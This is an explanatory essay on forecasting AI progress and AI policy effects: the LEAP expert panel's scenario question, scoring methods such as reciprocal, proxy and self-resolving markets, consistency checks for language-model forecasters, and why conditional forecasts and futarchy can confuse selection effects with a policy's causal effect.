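| Freelance software jobs | AI handles about half of those that take an expert 8 hours | AI handles almost all that take an expert up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
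| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | They load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | They do it in any US home as fast as most people | They do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

The scenarios describe what AI can do at a reasonable cost, regardless of how many people use it. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. Experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them answering 10% or less for rapid progress and another quarter answering 30% or more.

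A panel vote in 2030 makes it possible to score these forecasts. If 35% of the panel chooses rapid progress, an expert who predicted 23% was off by 12 percentage points, even if the panel is wrong about the state of AI.

### Is the slow scenario slow?

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the question's slow scenario assumes advances close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Respondents who expected AI to stall had to choose a scenario with robots that load dishwashers, because it was the nearest match. Bouchard's main concern was anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards what they have just read. Respondents who see three ambitious scenarios may treat the least ambitious as the minimum.

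In the report's summary, Murphy and colleagues added to the confusion by writing that slow progress meant AI would "plateau at close-to-current levels", a description few readers would connect with robots doing housework.

Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied under Bouchard's post that "best matching" also covers worlds slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one, and that the panel could understand this. Murphy said that more scenarios would have made a long survey longer, and that other LEAP questions cover the extremes better. Murphy added that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

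Each side may have had different parts of the scenario in mind. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an Anthropic model had 80% reliability on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. If that task length doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR has estimated for its main measure, it would have passed eight hours around October. The survey's median expert expected it to reach eight hours in 2030. Household robots may not advance that fast. By 2030 the panel may have to judge a world with the software of the rapid scenario and the robots of the slow one, and its instructions are only to decide which scenario fits best overall. Two panelists who agree on every fact could vote differently because one gives software more weight.

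Nobody can measure the anchoring effect from one version of a question. Bouchard points to an earlier survey by the same institute on the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Murphy replies that this example is about the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities. That distinction is fair, since 23% and 28% are not small, but a more modest effect is still possible here. The institute could test for one by showing half of its respondents a slow scenario in which AI barely improves.

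### What a forecast vote share means

The original report described the results as a 23% "chance" of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Bouchard pointed out that the survey had not asked for the chance of each scenario. Suppose one forecaster is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario, and another is 99% sure of it. Both will answer 30%, if the first one's doubts are spread evenly above and below that figure. You can't tell from their answers how confident either is, and neither has said that slow progress has a 30% chance.

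The problem goes further, because an expected vote share mixes a view about AI with a view about the panel:

expected share = P(rapid) × (share voting rapid if it is) + P(not rapid) × (share voting rapid if it isn't)

Two people with very different beliefs about AI can therefore give the same answer.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Share voting rapid if it is | Share voting rapid if it isn't | Expected share |
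|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 20% | 75% | 10% | 23% |
| Second forecaster | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |

The expected share of panelists who vote for rapid progress is guaranteed to equal the chance of rapid progress only if every panelist votes for the correct scenario. Otherwise, when rapid progress is unlikely, mistaken votes tend to raise the share, because there are more futures in which panelists can wrongly see rapid progress than futures in which they can miss it.

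The 23% can still be read as the probability of a different event, that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will vote for rapid progress. This holds only if respondents expect a squared-error score, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible results, whereas an absolute-error score rewards forecasting the median. Bouchard gives the example of asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree one way or the other, so Bouchard reasons that someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer 100%. That is the best answer under absolute error, but the best answer under squared error is 51%.

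Few people would work this out during a survey that took the median expert 44 minutes. At least one respondent said afterwards that he had misread the question. Others probably did too, because the report itself described the question in several incompatible ways.

Murphy defended the use of probabilities as an appeal to intersubjective resolution, in which a crowd's judgment stands in for the truth, and argued that the format lets the institute reward accuracy. But the institute did change the text. Bouchard noted on 2 December 2025 that the report now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the corrected wording for both figures. The new description matches the question, but it can't show what people who misread the question meant.

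A clearer survey would ask respondents separately for their own probability of each scenario and for the share of the panel they expect to recognise it if it comes true. The two forecasters in the table would then give different answers. The institute could score only the forecasts about votes, so it would have to take people's own probabilities on trust.

The vote may also be less neutral than an outside event, because many of the voters will be judging their own forecasts. One vote among 339 moves the result by only 0.3 percentage points, so nobody has much to gain by voting strategically, but people who expected slow progress may sincerely see less progress, as Tetlock's hedgehogs might. The panel's membership also changes. Only 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first survey and the eighth, about nine months later, and the vote is still four years away.

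### When the panel's verdict becomes the condition

Later LEAP surveys worded some of these questions differently. In the eighth, in April and May 2026, respondents estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This wording solves the problem of the two forecasters who are 51% and 99% sure, because they now give different answers. Those answers still combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel.

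Experts then gave a date assuming that the majority does agree, and the median was 2050. That second answer is a conditional forecast whose condition is a vote. The definition of AGI could cause a dispute. The main text requires an AI system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote refers instead to "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. A system could meet the first standard years before the second.

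The survey also repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale that runs to 10. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Repeating a question tracks changes of opinion without waiting for the question to resolve, but it can't show whether the new opinion is more accurate.

In the ninth survey, from May and June 2026, the scenarios became conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave it a 5% chance by 2050 if progress to 2030 is rapid and 1% if it is slow. The tenth survey used the scenarios the same way for forecasts of AI's benefits. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*,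 the median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) describe a survey of economists that also uses similar scenarios as conditions.

To score any of these forecasts, someone will have to rule on which scenario occurred. If the panel's most common choice decides it, the most likely result based on the first survey is moderate progress, and neither the slow nor the rapid forecasts would count. If the panel splits evenly between moderate and rapid, a few votes in 2030 would determine which life-expectancy forecast gets a score in 2100. The institute could instead weight the branches by the votes, as the previous section described, but this introduces distortions.

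Questions about plain events don't need the vote, but they can leave out events that matter. The ninth survey also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute decided this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them. The ruling fits the question's wording, but many people would say a government had restricted an AI model.

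### Scoring forecasters against another group

A platform can compare forecasters with one another when it can't wait until 2030 for an outcome, or when a forecast's condition was never met. Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed one way to do this, called reciprocal scoring, in 2021.

1. The organisers recruit two groups of skilled forecasters and keep them apart.
2. Both groups answer the same question, and each person knows that the score will depend on how close their answer is to the other group's median.
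3. The organisers pay the people who came closest.

Suppose forecasters estimate the chance of an accident if Congress passes no AI law, and Congress then passes one. A researcher can still score their forecasts by asking a second group the same question and measuring each forecast's squared error against that group's median. If the median is 58%, a forecast of 60% has a squared error of 0.0004, and a forecast of 75% has one of 0.0289. The same method works when people dispute whether the condition was met, because the score doesn't depend on whether it was met or whether an accident happened.

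Under reciprocal scoring, forecasters do best by predicting the other group's median. This matches their honest answer if they expect the other group to reach, on average, the same conclusion they did. Karger and colleagues reasoned that when the other group is skilled and also trying to be right, the truth is the most natural answer for both groups to converge on. In one experiment, using questions whose answers would become known, they found that people under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as people under an ordinary proper score. In another, two separate groups gave similar estimates of how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19.

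The first experiment is the better evidence because it compared forecasts with real outcomes. Two groups can also agree because they read the same sources. If an influential essay has convinced both groups that an accident is unlikely, they will score each other highly whether or not they are right.

The method also discourages people from using knowledge that others lack. Suppose an engineer knows about an unpublished safety fault and puts the chance of an accident at 80%, but expects the other group to say 55%. If the group does say 55%, reporting 80% would give the engineer a squared error of about 0.06, while reporting 55% would give no error. If the engineer reported 55% for the better score, the organisers would lose the most useful information in the study. Letting the groups exchange evidence reduces this problem but makes them less independent.

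### Using the crowd in place of the outcome

Witkowski and colleagues studied a more general form of peer scoring in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017), which replaces the outcome with a proxy, such as the average of everyone else's forecasts. If the proxy is q and a forecaster reports r, the penalty is (r − q)². By the same algebra as for the Brier score, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting E[q], the value they expect the proxy to take. The score is therefore proper if that value equals the forecaster's own probability.

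A good proxy can rank forecasters more reliably than the outcome does, because it removes luck. Suppose the true probability of an accident is 60%, one forecaster says 70% and another says 40%. If no accident happens, their Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.16, so the worse forecaster gets the better (lower) score. Scored against a proxy of 60%, they get 0.01 and 0.04, which is the right order. Witkowski and colleagues tested their proxy scoring rule on data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament and found it competitive with ordinary scores when there were few questions. This is often the case for conditional forecasts about AI, because annulment leaves few of them to score.

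If the crowd says 60% and the true probability is 30%, a proxy score based on the crowd's forecast favours a forecaster who said 70% over one who said 40%, even though 40% is much closer to the true probability. More questions would not correct this if the crowd makes the same mistake on all of them. A crowd score is therefore least useful for finding people who understand AI better than the crowd does.

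Forecasters may also have a reason to shade their answers even when nobody has unusual knowledge. Imagine that everyone starts from 50% and each person gets one private clue that points the right way 70% of the time. Someone whose clue points to an accident should believe 70%. There is then a 58% chance that a peer's clue also points to an accident and a 42% chance that it doesn't, and the peer will say 70% or 30% accordingly. The forecaster expects the peer's answer to average

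0.58 × 70% + 0.42 × 30% = 53%

Paid for agreement with this peer, the forecaster should report 53% and hide most of what the clue revealed.

### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) addresses this problem by comparing each forecaster with someone who knows much more. Forecasters in its market report one after another.

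1. One forecaster at a time sees all the earlier forecasts and submits a new one.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. If that probability is 2%, the market takes 50 forecasts on average.
3. The final forecast takes the place of the outcome. Earlier forecasters gain if they moved the market towards it and lose if they moved the market away.
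4. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, because too few people come after them for the comparison to be fair.

The payment in the third step adapts the log score. If the final forecast is f, a forecaster who moves the market from a to b receives

f × ln(b/a) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))

Someone who moves the market from 50% to 60% gains 0.06 if the final forecast is 70%, and loses 0.10 if it is 30%.

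Forecasters do best by reporting honestly if the last forecaster is well informed and honest. Suppose someone believes 60% and thinks that further evidence will move people to either 90% or 30%. For 60% to be a sensible belief now, the two must be equally likely, so the expected final forecast is also 60%. A forecaster might still try to mislead later forecasters, because the payment formula favours confident agreement, but this becomes less effective as more people add their own information.

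Srinivasan and colleagues derive how much later information is enough to keep this distortion small. In the example of private clues, their formula gives the following amounts as enough to keep the final forecast that a forecaster expects within one percentage point of their own belief.

| How often each clue points the right way | Later clues that are enough |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11 |
| 70% | 45 |
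| 60% | 149 |

Their proof makes five assumptions. First, all forecasters reason perfectly, care only about their expected payment, and know this about each other. Second, they start from the same beliefs. Third, different clues lead to different forecasts, so others can infer the clue from the forecast. Fourth, the clues are independent of each other given the truth. Fifth, every clue carries at least some minimum amount of information but is not close to decisive.

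The independence assumption is the hardest to accept for forecasts about AI, because forecasters read the same evaluations, company announcements and blogs. Fifty people who have all read one misleading benchmark report provide roughly as much independent evidence as one person. The last forecaster then shares their error, and the market pays everyone who moved their forecast towards it.

Even under the five assumptions, the proof shows only that nobody gains by being dishonest if everyone else is honest. Forecasters who expect later participants to report the fashionable view can profit by reporting it early. The design does discourage copying, since people who merely repeat the current forecast earn nothing unless they are among the last few participants. Simpler peer-scoring schemes can pay people who all give the same uninformative answer. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, players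 under such a scheme often settled on reports that ignored their private information, while players who got a fixed payment were mostly truthful. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on methods of this kind as limited and mixed, with results that depend on the details of the scheme.

### Checking whether forecasts fit together

A consistency check can find some errors on the day people make their forecasts. Take a condition C, an outcome Y, and the rule that connects them:

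P(Y) = P(Y given C) × P(C) + P(Y given not C) × P(not C)

In the running example, C is "Congress passes no AI law". A forecaster who gives C a 60% chance, and gives the accident a 70% chance without a law and 30% with one, has to give the accident a 54% chance overall. If the forecaster said 45% instead and were willing to trade at these probabilities, a trader could take their money without knowing anything about AI. The trader would buy an "accident" contract from the forecaster for $0.45 and sell the forecaster two others, "no law and an accident" for $0.42 and "a law and an accident" for $0.12. If the accident happens, the trader collects $1 and pays out $1, and if it doesn't, none of the contracts pays, so the trader keeps 9 cents either way.

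The check shows that at least one of the four numbers is wrong, but not which. Raising the overall forecast to 54% would remove the inconsistency, and so would lowering the chance of no law from 60% to 37.5%. Some errors can be found even without a forecast of the condition. The overall probability must lie between the two conditional ones, so a forecaster who answers 70% and 30% cannot consistently say 25% overall.

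This kind of check is useful for disputed conditions because it can reveal a misunderstanding before the dispute begins. In the earlier example, counting laws about government procurement as AI laws gives a 60% chance of no law, and leaving them out gives 80%. Suppose a forecaster leaves them out when estimating the chance of a law but counts them in the two conditional forecasts. The answers then imply

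0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

while the forecaster's overall estimate is 54%. A platform that notices the gap can ask which laws the forecaster had in mind, and perhaps reword the question.

A platform should run the consistency check on each person's answers, not on the group's medians, because the medians can be inconsistent even when each person's answers are consistent. The three forecasters in the previous section were each consistent, with overall probabilities of 57%, 40% and 20%. Their median overall forecast is 40%, but their median answers to the other three questions imply 39%. The gap can be much larger in a group that disagrees more.

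Computers can run thousands of such checks on AI forecasters, which can answer many related questions without fatigue. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, published by Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues in December 2024, describes an automated system that generates questions, combines them into logically related sets, collects a model's forecasts and calculates how much a trader could earn from the contradictions. For example, if a model gave the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the 2024 presidential election, a trader could use those odds to sell a $1 contract on each party for a total of $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

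They also scored the models on questions with known answers and found that the more consistent models tended to have better Brier scores. This suggests that consistency can indicate, years before long-range questions resolve, which models forecast well. The researchers released a set of questions that resolve in 2028 so that others can test the relationship over a longer period.

The correlation might not hold if developers trained models to pass the checks. A model can be perfectly consistent by treating all events as unrelated coin tosses and answering 50% to each, or 25% to any two together. People can do the same. Forecaster C in the previous section gave the accident a 20% chance with or without a law, and 20% overall. Those forecasts satisfy the rule exactly, but C still came last when the accident happened.

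## Why a conditional probability is not the effect of a policy

Even when a forecaster is honest, well calibrated and consistent, an official who relies on the gap between their two conditional forecasts can choose the worse policy. One forecast is for futures in which a law passes and the other is for futures in which none does, and those futures may differ in other ways too. A gap that arises because the condition tends to come true in certain circumstances is called a selection effect, and it can be large enough to make a helpful law look dangerous.

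### A helpful law that looks dangerous

Suppose Congress may pass a strict AI law by the end of 2027, and forecasters are estimating the chance of a billion-dollar AI accident in 2028 or 2029. (The numbers are invented for this example.) In 50 of 100 equally likely futures, AI systems cause alarming incidents during 2027, such as power cuts and large thefts. The other 50 are calm. The incidents frighten Congress into acting, but they also indicate that AI is more dangerous in those futures. The law makes an accident less likely in both kinds of future.

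| | Futures | Law passes in | Chance of an accident with the law | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 50 | 40 | 60% | 80% |
| Calm | 50 | 10 | 10% | 20% |

Of the 40 alarming futures with the law, 60%, or 24, have an accident. The same calculation gives the number of accidents in each of the other cells.

| | Futures with the law | Accidents | Futures without it | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
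| Alarming | 40 | 24 | 10 | 8 |
| Calm | 10 | 1 | 40 | 8 |
| Total | 50 | 25 | 50 | 16 |

The probability of an accident is therefore 25/50, or 50%, given the law, and 16/50, or 32%, given no law. Anyone who mistook this difference for the law's effect would conclude that the law raises the risk by 18 percentage points.

The law's effect is the difference in accident risk between passing it in all of the same 100 futures and passing it in none. If Congress passed it in all of them, there would be accidents in 30 alarming futures and 5 calm ones, a risk of 35%. If Congress passed it in none, there would be accidents in 40 alarming futures and 10 calm ones, a risk of 50%, so the law lowers the risk by 15 percentage points. Statisticians write the 35% as P(accident given do(law)), where "do" means that somebody imposes the law whatever the circumstances.

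The two calculations disagree because four in five of the futures with the law are alarming, against one in five of those without it. The 50 futures that got the law would have had 34 accidents without it, or 68%. The gap splits into two parts:

50% − 32% = (50% − 68%) + (68% − 32%) = −18 points + 36 points

The first part is the law's effect where it passed. The second is the selection effect, which is twice as large and has the opposite sign.

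More skilful forecasters wouldn't remove it. The correct conditional forecasts are 50% and 32%, and a proper scoring rule rewards people for giving them. Someone who instead reported 35% and 50% to help officials would worsen their expected Brier score by about 0.027.

A ruling on a disputed condition can change the size of the selection effect. If resolvers count only emergency statutes, the condition will be met mostly in futures where something alarming has happened. If they also count routine procurement laws, which pass in calm years too, the futures where the condition is met will be more like those where it isn't, but many of the laws that count will do little about accidents.

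The same caution applies to the expert survey in the previous section. Its forecasts of an AI catastrophe were 5% after rapid progress and 1% after slow progress. This doesn't imply that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths, because whatever made progress slow might also have made the world safer or more dangerous.

### The comparison with observational studies

The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), argued that conditional markets share the faults of observational studies. In such a study, researchers compare people who chose to take a drug with people who didn't, and the two groups may differ in health or income. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so a difference in results is evidence of what the drug does. The problem remains even if market prices equal the true conditional probabilities, as Dynomight assumed for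 the sake of argument, because these are the wrong probabilities for choosing a policy.

In one of Dynomight's examples, a market shows that carbon emissions are more likely to rise with a climate treaty than without one. The treaty might cause the rise, or emissions might rise first and frighten voters into demanding a treaty that does nothing. The report's first example has the same problem. Its condition is a law by the end of 2027 and its outcome is an accident by the end of 2029, so an accident in early 2027 could lead to the law.

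A third factor can also cause both the condition and the outcome. In 2022 a Manifold market gave an 18% chance of a nuclear launch that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Dynomight calculated from related prices that the chance was 5.4% without one. The obvious explanation for the difference is that a no-fly zone would lead to combat between NATO and Russian planes, and Dynomight thought this explanation was probably right. But a declaration would also show that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and such leaders might also send tanks.

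Question writers can deal with reverse causation by counting only outcomes that come after the condition. In the worked example, the law has to pass by the end of 2027 and only later accidents count. The selection effect remains because the incidents came before both the law and those accidents.

They can also ask about each kind of future separately. With four conditional forecasts, one for each combination of law and incidents, the example gives 60% against 80% in alarming futures and 10% against 20% in calm ones. Weighting each kind of future by its probability then recovers the effect:

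P(accident given do(law)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, gives this formula. It also constructs a presidential election that has no effect on the risk of a nuclear attack. The risk is 2/7 whoever wins, but a market would put it at 1/3 if one candidate wins and 1/4 if the other does. The post explains that the formula is hard to use because each further yes-or-no factor doubles the number of forecasts. Ten factors would require 2,048 forecasts, and the platform would annul nearly all of them. People would also disagree about which factors to include. For AI, each factor would be another condition to dispute, because somebody would have to rule on whether, for example, the incidents of 2027 were "alarming".

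Choosing which factors to hold equal takes judgment too. Dynomight points out that they should include everything that influences both the condition and the outcome, but nothing that the condition changes. If the law works by making companies spend more on safety, a forecaster who compares only futures with equal safety spending will miss the law's benefit.

### The coin experiment

Robin Hanson proposed *futarchy*, a form of government that adopts a policy when conditional markets predict that it will improve an agreed measure of welfare. In 2025 Dynomight described a test with two coins to show that the selection effect remains even when prices alone decide, without a frightened legislature.

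1. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time.
2. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands the same way. There is a 59% chance that it always lands heads.
3. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads.
4. The organiser reveals the nature of coin B 24 hours before trading closes.
5. The organiser then flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

Before the announcement, coin A is the slightly better choice. Bolton Bailey ran the test on Manifold with play money, and traders pushed coin B to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the platform's newsletter. Another user opened derivative markets on both coins to try to correct the prices, but the gap remained.

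A trader might buy a coin B contract for 80 cents before the announcement. If B always lands heads, the contract's price jumps, the organiser flips B and the contract pays $1. If B always lands tails, the price collapses, the organiser flips coin A instead and the trader gets the 80 cents back. Because of this refund, the trader can make money but can't lose any, so the price should rise towards $1.

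What keeps it below $1 is the chance that the wrong coin has the higher price at the close. Call that chance α, and suppose it is the same for both kinds of trick coin. The break-even odds are then

(59/41) × (1 − α)/α

A price of 90 cents is consistent with believing that traders will get the final ranking wrong about 14% of the time. This figure comes from the odds formula for selective annulment in the earlier section on incentives. Here, refunds remove most of the cases where coin B lands tails.

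Bailey's test didn't lead to a bad choice, because everyone knew what coin B was by the close. Dynomight accepted this and proposed a version in which the flaw lasts until the decision. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market at once, a 2 reveals coin B, and any other number changes nothing. The market is therefore equally likely to close before or after the announcement. If coin B is in the lead before it, the fair price U satisfies

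U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × U)

which gives about 74 cents. If the market closes early, the organiser flips B although A was the better choice.

The loss in that case is only one percentage point, but it could be much larger. By the same calculation, a trick coin with a 45% chance of always landing heads would trade at 62 cents and still beat a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

The Manifold article grants that the experiment worked but compares the flaw to gerrymandering, which is a real weakness of elections and not a reason to abolish them. It argues that the result needs artificial conditions: known odds, a promised announcement before the close, and a market that decides by itself. But traders don't need to know the exact odds, as long as they expect news that will affect both the choice and their view of the outcome. Anyone forecasting AI policy a year ahead expects such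 news.

The article also reports a more favorable test, in which Manifold's traders used conditional markets to choose their moves in a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors. They won 4–3, but traders choosing at random would have won half the time.

### Hanson's replies

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that both versions of the coin market produce badly biased prices, and calculated the size of the bias. He calls the problem *decision selection bias* and says he has discussed it since 1999. In his account, it arises only when new information appears after traders set the price and somebody then uses that information to decide. Without that new information, traders can't learn anything from the decision.

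Hanson illustrates this in *Decision Selection Bias* with a company that may dismiss its chief executive. In a simplified version, two situations are equally likely, and the board can tell them apart but traders can't.

| | Share price if dismissed | Share price if kept | Board's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First situation | $100 | $60 | Dismiss |
| Second situation | $110 | $120 | Keep |
| Average | $105 | $90 | |

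Given what traders know, dismissal is better by $15. But they also know that the board will dismiss the executive in the first situation and keep them in the second. The conditional prices are therefore $100 for dismissal and $120 for keeping, which would wrongly lead anyone without the board's information to keep the executive. The board does well to ignore the market because it knows which situation it is in.

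Hanson chose the numbers in his illustration to show a worst case. He then varied how the two share prices move together and found that the ranking seldom reversed. This is somewhat reassuring for company boards, but it is weak evidence about AI laws. Legislatures often act because something has gone wrong, and that pattern causes reversals. Even when the ranking doesn't reverse, the gap between the conditional forecasts can be far from the policy's true effect.

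One of Hanson's remedies is to let the market make the decision. Two others come from the lecture slides in which he split a dollar into contracts. The organisers can let the decision-makers and their advisers trade in the market, and they can announce when the decision will come and use the prices from just before it. He now adds that the organisers should pay extra for information shortly before the decision, so that prices reflect the information in time.

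The timing remedy works in the regulation example, at least in principle. On the day before the vote, everyone knows whether 2027 has been alarming. If it has, the forecasts are 60% with the law and 80% without it. If it hasn't, they are 10% and 20%. Both pairs show that the law helps. But an official who wanted advice a year earlier has to wait until the day before the vote, and a long-running Metaculus question has to cover the whole period when the news arrives.

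Letting insiders trade helps only with facts that somebody already knows. For example, a congressional aide who knew of a secret report on an AI failure could trade on it, and those trades would move both prices towards their correct values. But no insider in 2026 can know about incidents that haven't happened yet.

Congress is unlikely to agree to let the market decide. Anders_H had reached a similar solution for elections, in which the governing body promises in advance that the market alone will determine the next president. The promise has to be absolute, because traders will price in any other influence on the choice. The coin market failed even though such a promise was kept, so this remedy needs the timing remedy as well.

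When the date of a decision is uncertain, Hanson would split it into several decisions. In the second coin market, traders would compare three options just before each possible closing date: flip A, flip B, or wait. This is a good solution for an organisation that controls its own timetable, but a government responding to an AI emergency may not be able to wait.

### The claim that futarchy has no such flaw

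Some of futarchy's defenders go further than Hanson and deny that there is a flaw to fix. One of their arguments is that a trader whose bid moves an option into the lead can't treat the lead as a sign that others know something good about the option, because the trader's own money created it. The winning option's price should then be accurate, even if the prices of unlikely options are not.

This is right when the only news to come is other people's bids. It fails in the second coin market, where outside news may still arrive. Suppose a trader pays 61 cents for coin B, which raises its price above coin A's. If the market closes early, the trader loses 2 cents on average. If the announcement comes first, the trader gains 39 cents when B always lands heads and gets a refund otherwise. Overall, the trader makes an average profit of about 10 cents by putting the worse coin in the lead.

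Occasional randomness in how institutions decide reduces the bias only slightly. Real institutions sometimes ignore the evidence and act on a whim, and to that extent their decisions resemble a randomised trial. But if Congress decided by coin toss 5% of the time in the regulation example, the misleading gap would shrink only from 18 points to about 16. Paying out only on the decisions made at random would remove the bias entirely, but it has a drawback, discussed in the next section.

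### The Bronze Bull

Hanson's remedies assume that the bias comes from information outside the market. A later critique argues that traders can create the bias themselves. In its example, a proposal would spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. Everyone knows the statue would do slightly more harm than good. But traders believe that a market would approve such a waste only if the economy were strong. They therefore treat approval as evidence of a strong economy and predict high welfare if the statue is approved, so the market approves it.

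Suppose welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, each equally likely, and the bull costs 2. Traders put the chance of good times at 60% if the bull is approved and 40% if it is rejected.

- Given approval, expected welfare is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 − 2 = 78.
- Given rejection, it is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70.

The market price is 8 points higher if the bull is built, although building it causes a 2-point loss. If approval really does tend to coincide with good economic times, a trader who priced only the statue's real effect would lose money. The critique calls futarchy parasitic because traders profit from betting on the economy while the public pays for the statue.

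Conversely, a helpful policy can look harmful because it signals trouble. The critique's example is a bailout before a financial crisis, and a strict AI law is similar. Traders who think such a law would pass only if AI had become dangerous will forecast lower welfare if it passes, so the market may reject it.

The argument's weak point is that it assumes a link between approval and good times instead of deriving it from how people trade. If the market closes at 78 given approval and 70 given rejection, it approves the bull whatever the state of the economy. Traders then learn nothing about the economy from approval, so the price given approval should fall to 73.

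That doesn't fully fix futarchy. Welfare without the bull would average 75, but the rejection contract can stay at 70 because everyone who trades it gets a refund, so a small trader gains nothing by buying it. A trader rich enough to push the price above 73 would change the decision and collect 75 on average, so the false belief should persist only if nobody has the money and confidence to test it.

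The argument is more likely to hold when each trader has a private clue about the economy and the final prices combine those clues. Approval can then vary with the economy, and nobody knows the decision in advance. Hanson's advice to bring information out before the measuring period is meant for this situation, but some information may stay private. The critique's reply is that people need markets most when information is scattered.

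The size of the bias depends on two further assumptions. The first is that traders are quite unsure about the economy. If they were already 95% sure of good times, the signal would be worth about 2 points, just enough to cancel the cost of the bull. The second is that traders have a reason to bet on the economy through the market on the statue. If there were a busy market on welfare itself, they could bet there instead, and everyone could learn from its price most of what approval might reveal. One defender proposed cheaper collateral in response to a narrower part of the critique, about the cost of trading when decisions are random, but that proposal doesn't address what approval signals about the economy.

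The Bronze Bull failure is therefore possible but not inevitable. The ordinary selection effect is a bigger worry for AI forecasts because it can arise without superstition among traders.

### When a conditional forecast is still useful

Many users of conditional forecasts don't need to know what causes what. An insurer deciding how much money to hold if an AI law passes should use the 50% from the regulation example, because it includes everything the law's passage would reveal about the world. If the insurer used the 35%, it would hold too little. The same applies to an emergency agency, or to a company writing separate plans for whether the law passes or fails.

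Conditional forecasts also help to locate disagreements. Suppose a second forecaster accepts everything in the example except that the law works, and so expects an accident in 80% of alarming futures and 20% of calm ones, with or without the law. This person would forecast 68% given the law and 32% given no law. The two forecasters differ only in their forecasts given the law, and the 18-point difference is their disagreement about the law's effect where it passes. Neither forecaster's own gap between the two conditional forecasts would have revealed this. Real forecasters disagree about many things at once, so a platform would have to ask for their reasons.

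The gap between the two forecasts comes closest to the true effect when the condition is settled almost by chance. Hanson has suggested election markets that count only if the vote is very close. Similarly, a question about AI could count only if a bill passes or fails by one or two votes. Suppose that 60% of futures with such a close vote are alarming, whether the bill passes or fails. The forecasts are then 40% with the law and 56% without it, so the law correctly appears to help.

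The resulting 16 points apply only to futures with close votes, so they differ slightly from the average effect of 15. Dynomight adds that a close vote can have effects of its own. For example, a narrow defeat might lead companies to adopt safeguards voluntarily to head off the next bill. Most forecasts under a rule like this would also be annulled.

### Estimating the effect directly

Researchers can also estimate a policy's effect without a conditional forecast. They build a model of how AI develops and run it with and without the policy, keeping everything else the same. Nothing in the model makes the policy more likely in dangerous futures, so there is no selection effect.

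Anthropic, for example, recently delayed training because of safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

A conditional question about the same delay could give the opposite impression. Suppose a platform had asked in October when dangerous capabilities would arrive if Anthropic delayed its next model, and when they would arrive if it didn't. A company is more likely to delay a model when it is worried by its own test results, so forecasters should have given an earlier date for the case where Anthropic delayed. A careless reader would conclude that delaying a model speeds up dangerous AI.

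Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, directly estimated the effect of a different policy. Dario Amodei had proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

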